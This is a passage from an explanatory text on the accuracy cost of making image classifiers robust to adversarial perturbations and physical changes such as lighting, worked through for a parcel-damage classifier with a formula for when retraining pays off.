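where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. The fit suggested that earlier teams had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters then beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about a point with the same training computation. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. That estimate assumes the same training methods, so a better method could change it.

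The predicted ceiling may come from the test images. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and they often couldn't name the right class either. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and some of these clearly showed a different one. If people got all the other attacked images right, their average accuracy on the full test would be about 90%, matching the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three people are a very small sample, but the result weakens the assumption that a change of 8 per pixel never alters the right answer. It also shows a limit of Yang's measurements, since an image can stay close to its original in pixel values and still look like something else.

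### Light, cameras and other physical changes

The cost of resisting attacks is a poor guide to the cost of handling a new camera. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with movements of up to about 10% of the image's width, and this didn't reduce ordinary accuracy at all:

| Training | Unaltered images | Worst rotation and movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
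| Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Random rotations and movements | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Worst of ten random ones for each image | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Worst of ten, with unlabelled images | 95.8% | 75.1% |

A likely reason is that the angle of an object has little to do with its class, so the network loses nothing useful by ignoring it. The same should hold for the overall brightness of a parcel photograph. It may not hold for faint shading, which could be the only sign of a shallow dent. If the company trains its classifier to ignore every small change in shading, the classifier could lose accuracy in good light.

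The loss of ordinary accuracy also depends on the training method. Among the ResNet-50 networks compared earlier, training on four kinds of corruption lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points, while DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered it by only 0.3 points and worked better on corrupted images.

Schmidt's proof is unlikely to apply to changes caused by a camera, unless damaged and undamaged parcels mostly go past different cameras. The proof works even if the attacker has to choose one fixed change for each class in advance, but those changes push the two classes towards each other. A single camera processes both classes in the same way, so it shouldn't produce that pattern.

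None of these experiments varied real lamps or cameras, so the company has to measure for itself how much ordinary accuracy it loses by retraining. It can run the old and the retrained classifier on the same photographs from camera A at 500 lux. If one classifier is right and the other wrong on 3% of parcels, estimating the difference in accuracy to within half a point takes about 4,600 photographs.

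### Weighing the loss against the expected conditions

Suppose a robust classifier is $c$ points less accurate than the ordinary one under the usual conditions and $g$ points more accurate under the changed ones. If a share $q$ of inputs will meet the changed conditions, the robust classifier makes fewer mistakes overall when

$$q\,g>(1-q)\,c\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

Suppose retraining on dim photographs lowers the parcel classifier's accuracy in good light from 94.4% to 93.9% and raises it in dim light from 85% to 90%. Retraining then improves overall accuracy if more than 9% of parcels arrive in dim light. If 20% do, overall accuracy rises from 92.5% to 93.1%, which means 60 fewer mistakes a day on 10,000 parcels. The company may be able to avoid losing any accuracy in good light by using a light meter to choose between the old classifier and the retrained one.

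The assumed share of altered images is much harder to justify when the alterations are deliberate attacks. In Raghunathan's CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 7.9 points and raises it on attacked images by 45, so it reduces the total number of mistakes only if attackers have altered more than 15% of the images. Adding unlabelled data to the training lowers that threshold to about 7%. Yang and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which encounter very few altered street signs. *Robust Alignment* (2026) summarises a method by the plain average of its ordinary and robust accuracy, which in effect assumes that half of all inputs are attacks.

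If a mistake on an attacked image costs ten times as much as one on an ordinary image, $g$ is multiplied by ten and the threshold falls from 15% to 1.7%. Senders who discover that a sticker gets them compensation will also use more stickers, so a low rate of fraud before the classifier is in use is weak evidence of a low rate afterwards. A classifier that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail on a sticker, which makes large changes to a few pixels.

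A classifier can also have a high average and still fail the company's requirement, which sets a minimum accuracy of 90% with camera A at 500 lux. A classifier that scored 87% there would fail, however accurate it was in the dark. The formula is useful for choosing among classifiers that meet the whole requirement.
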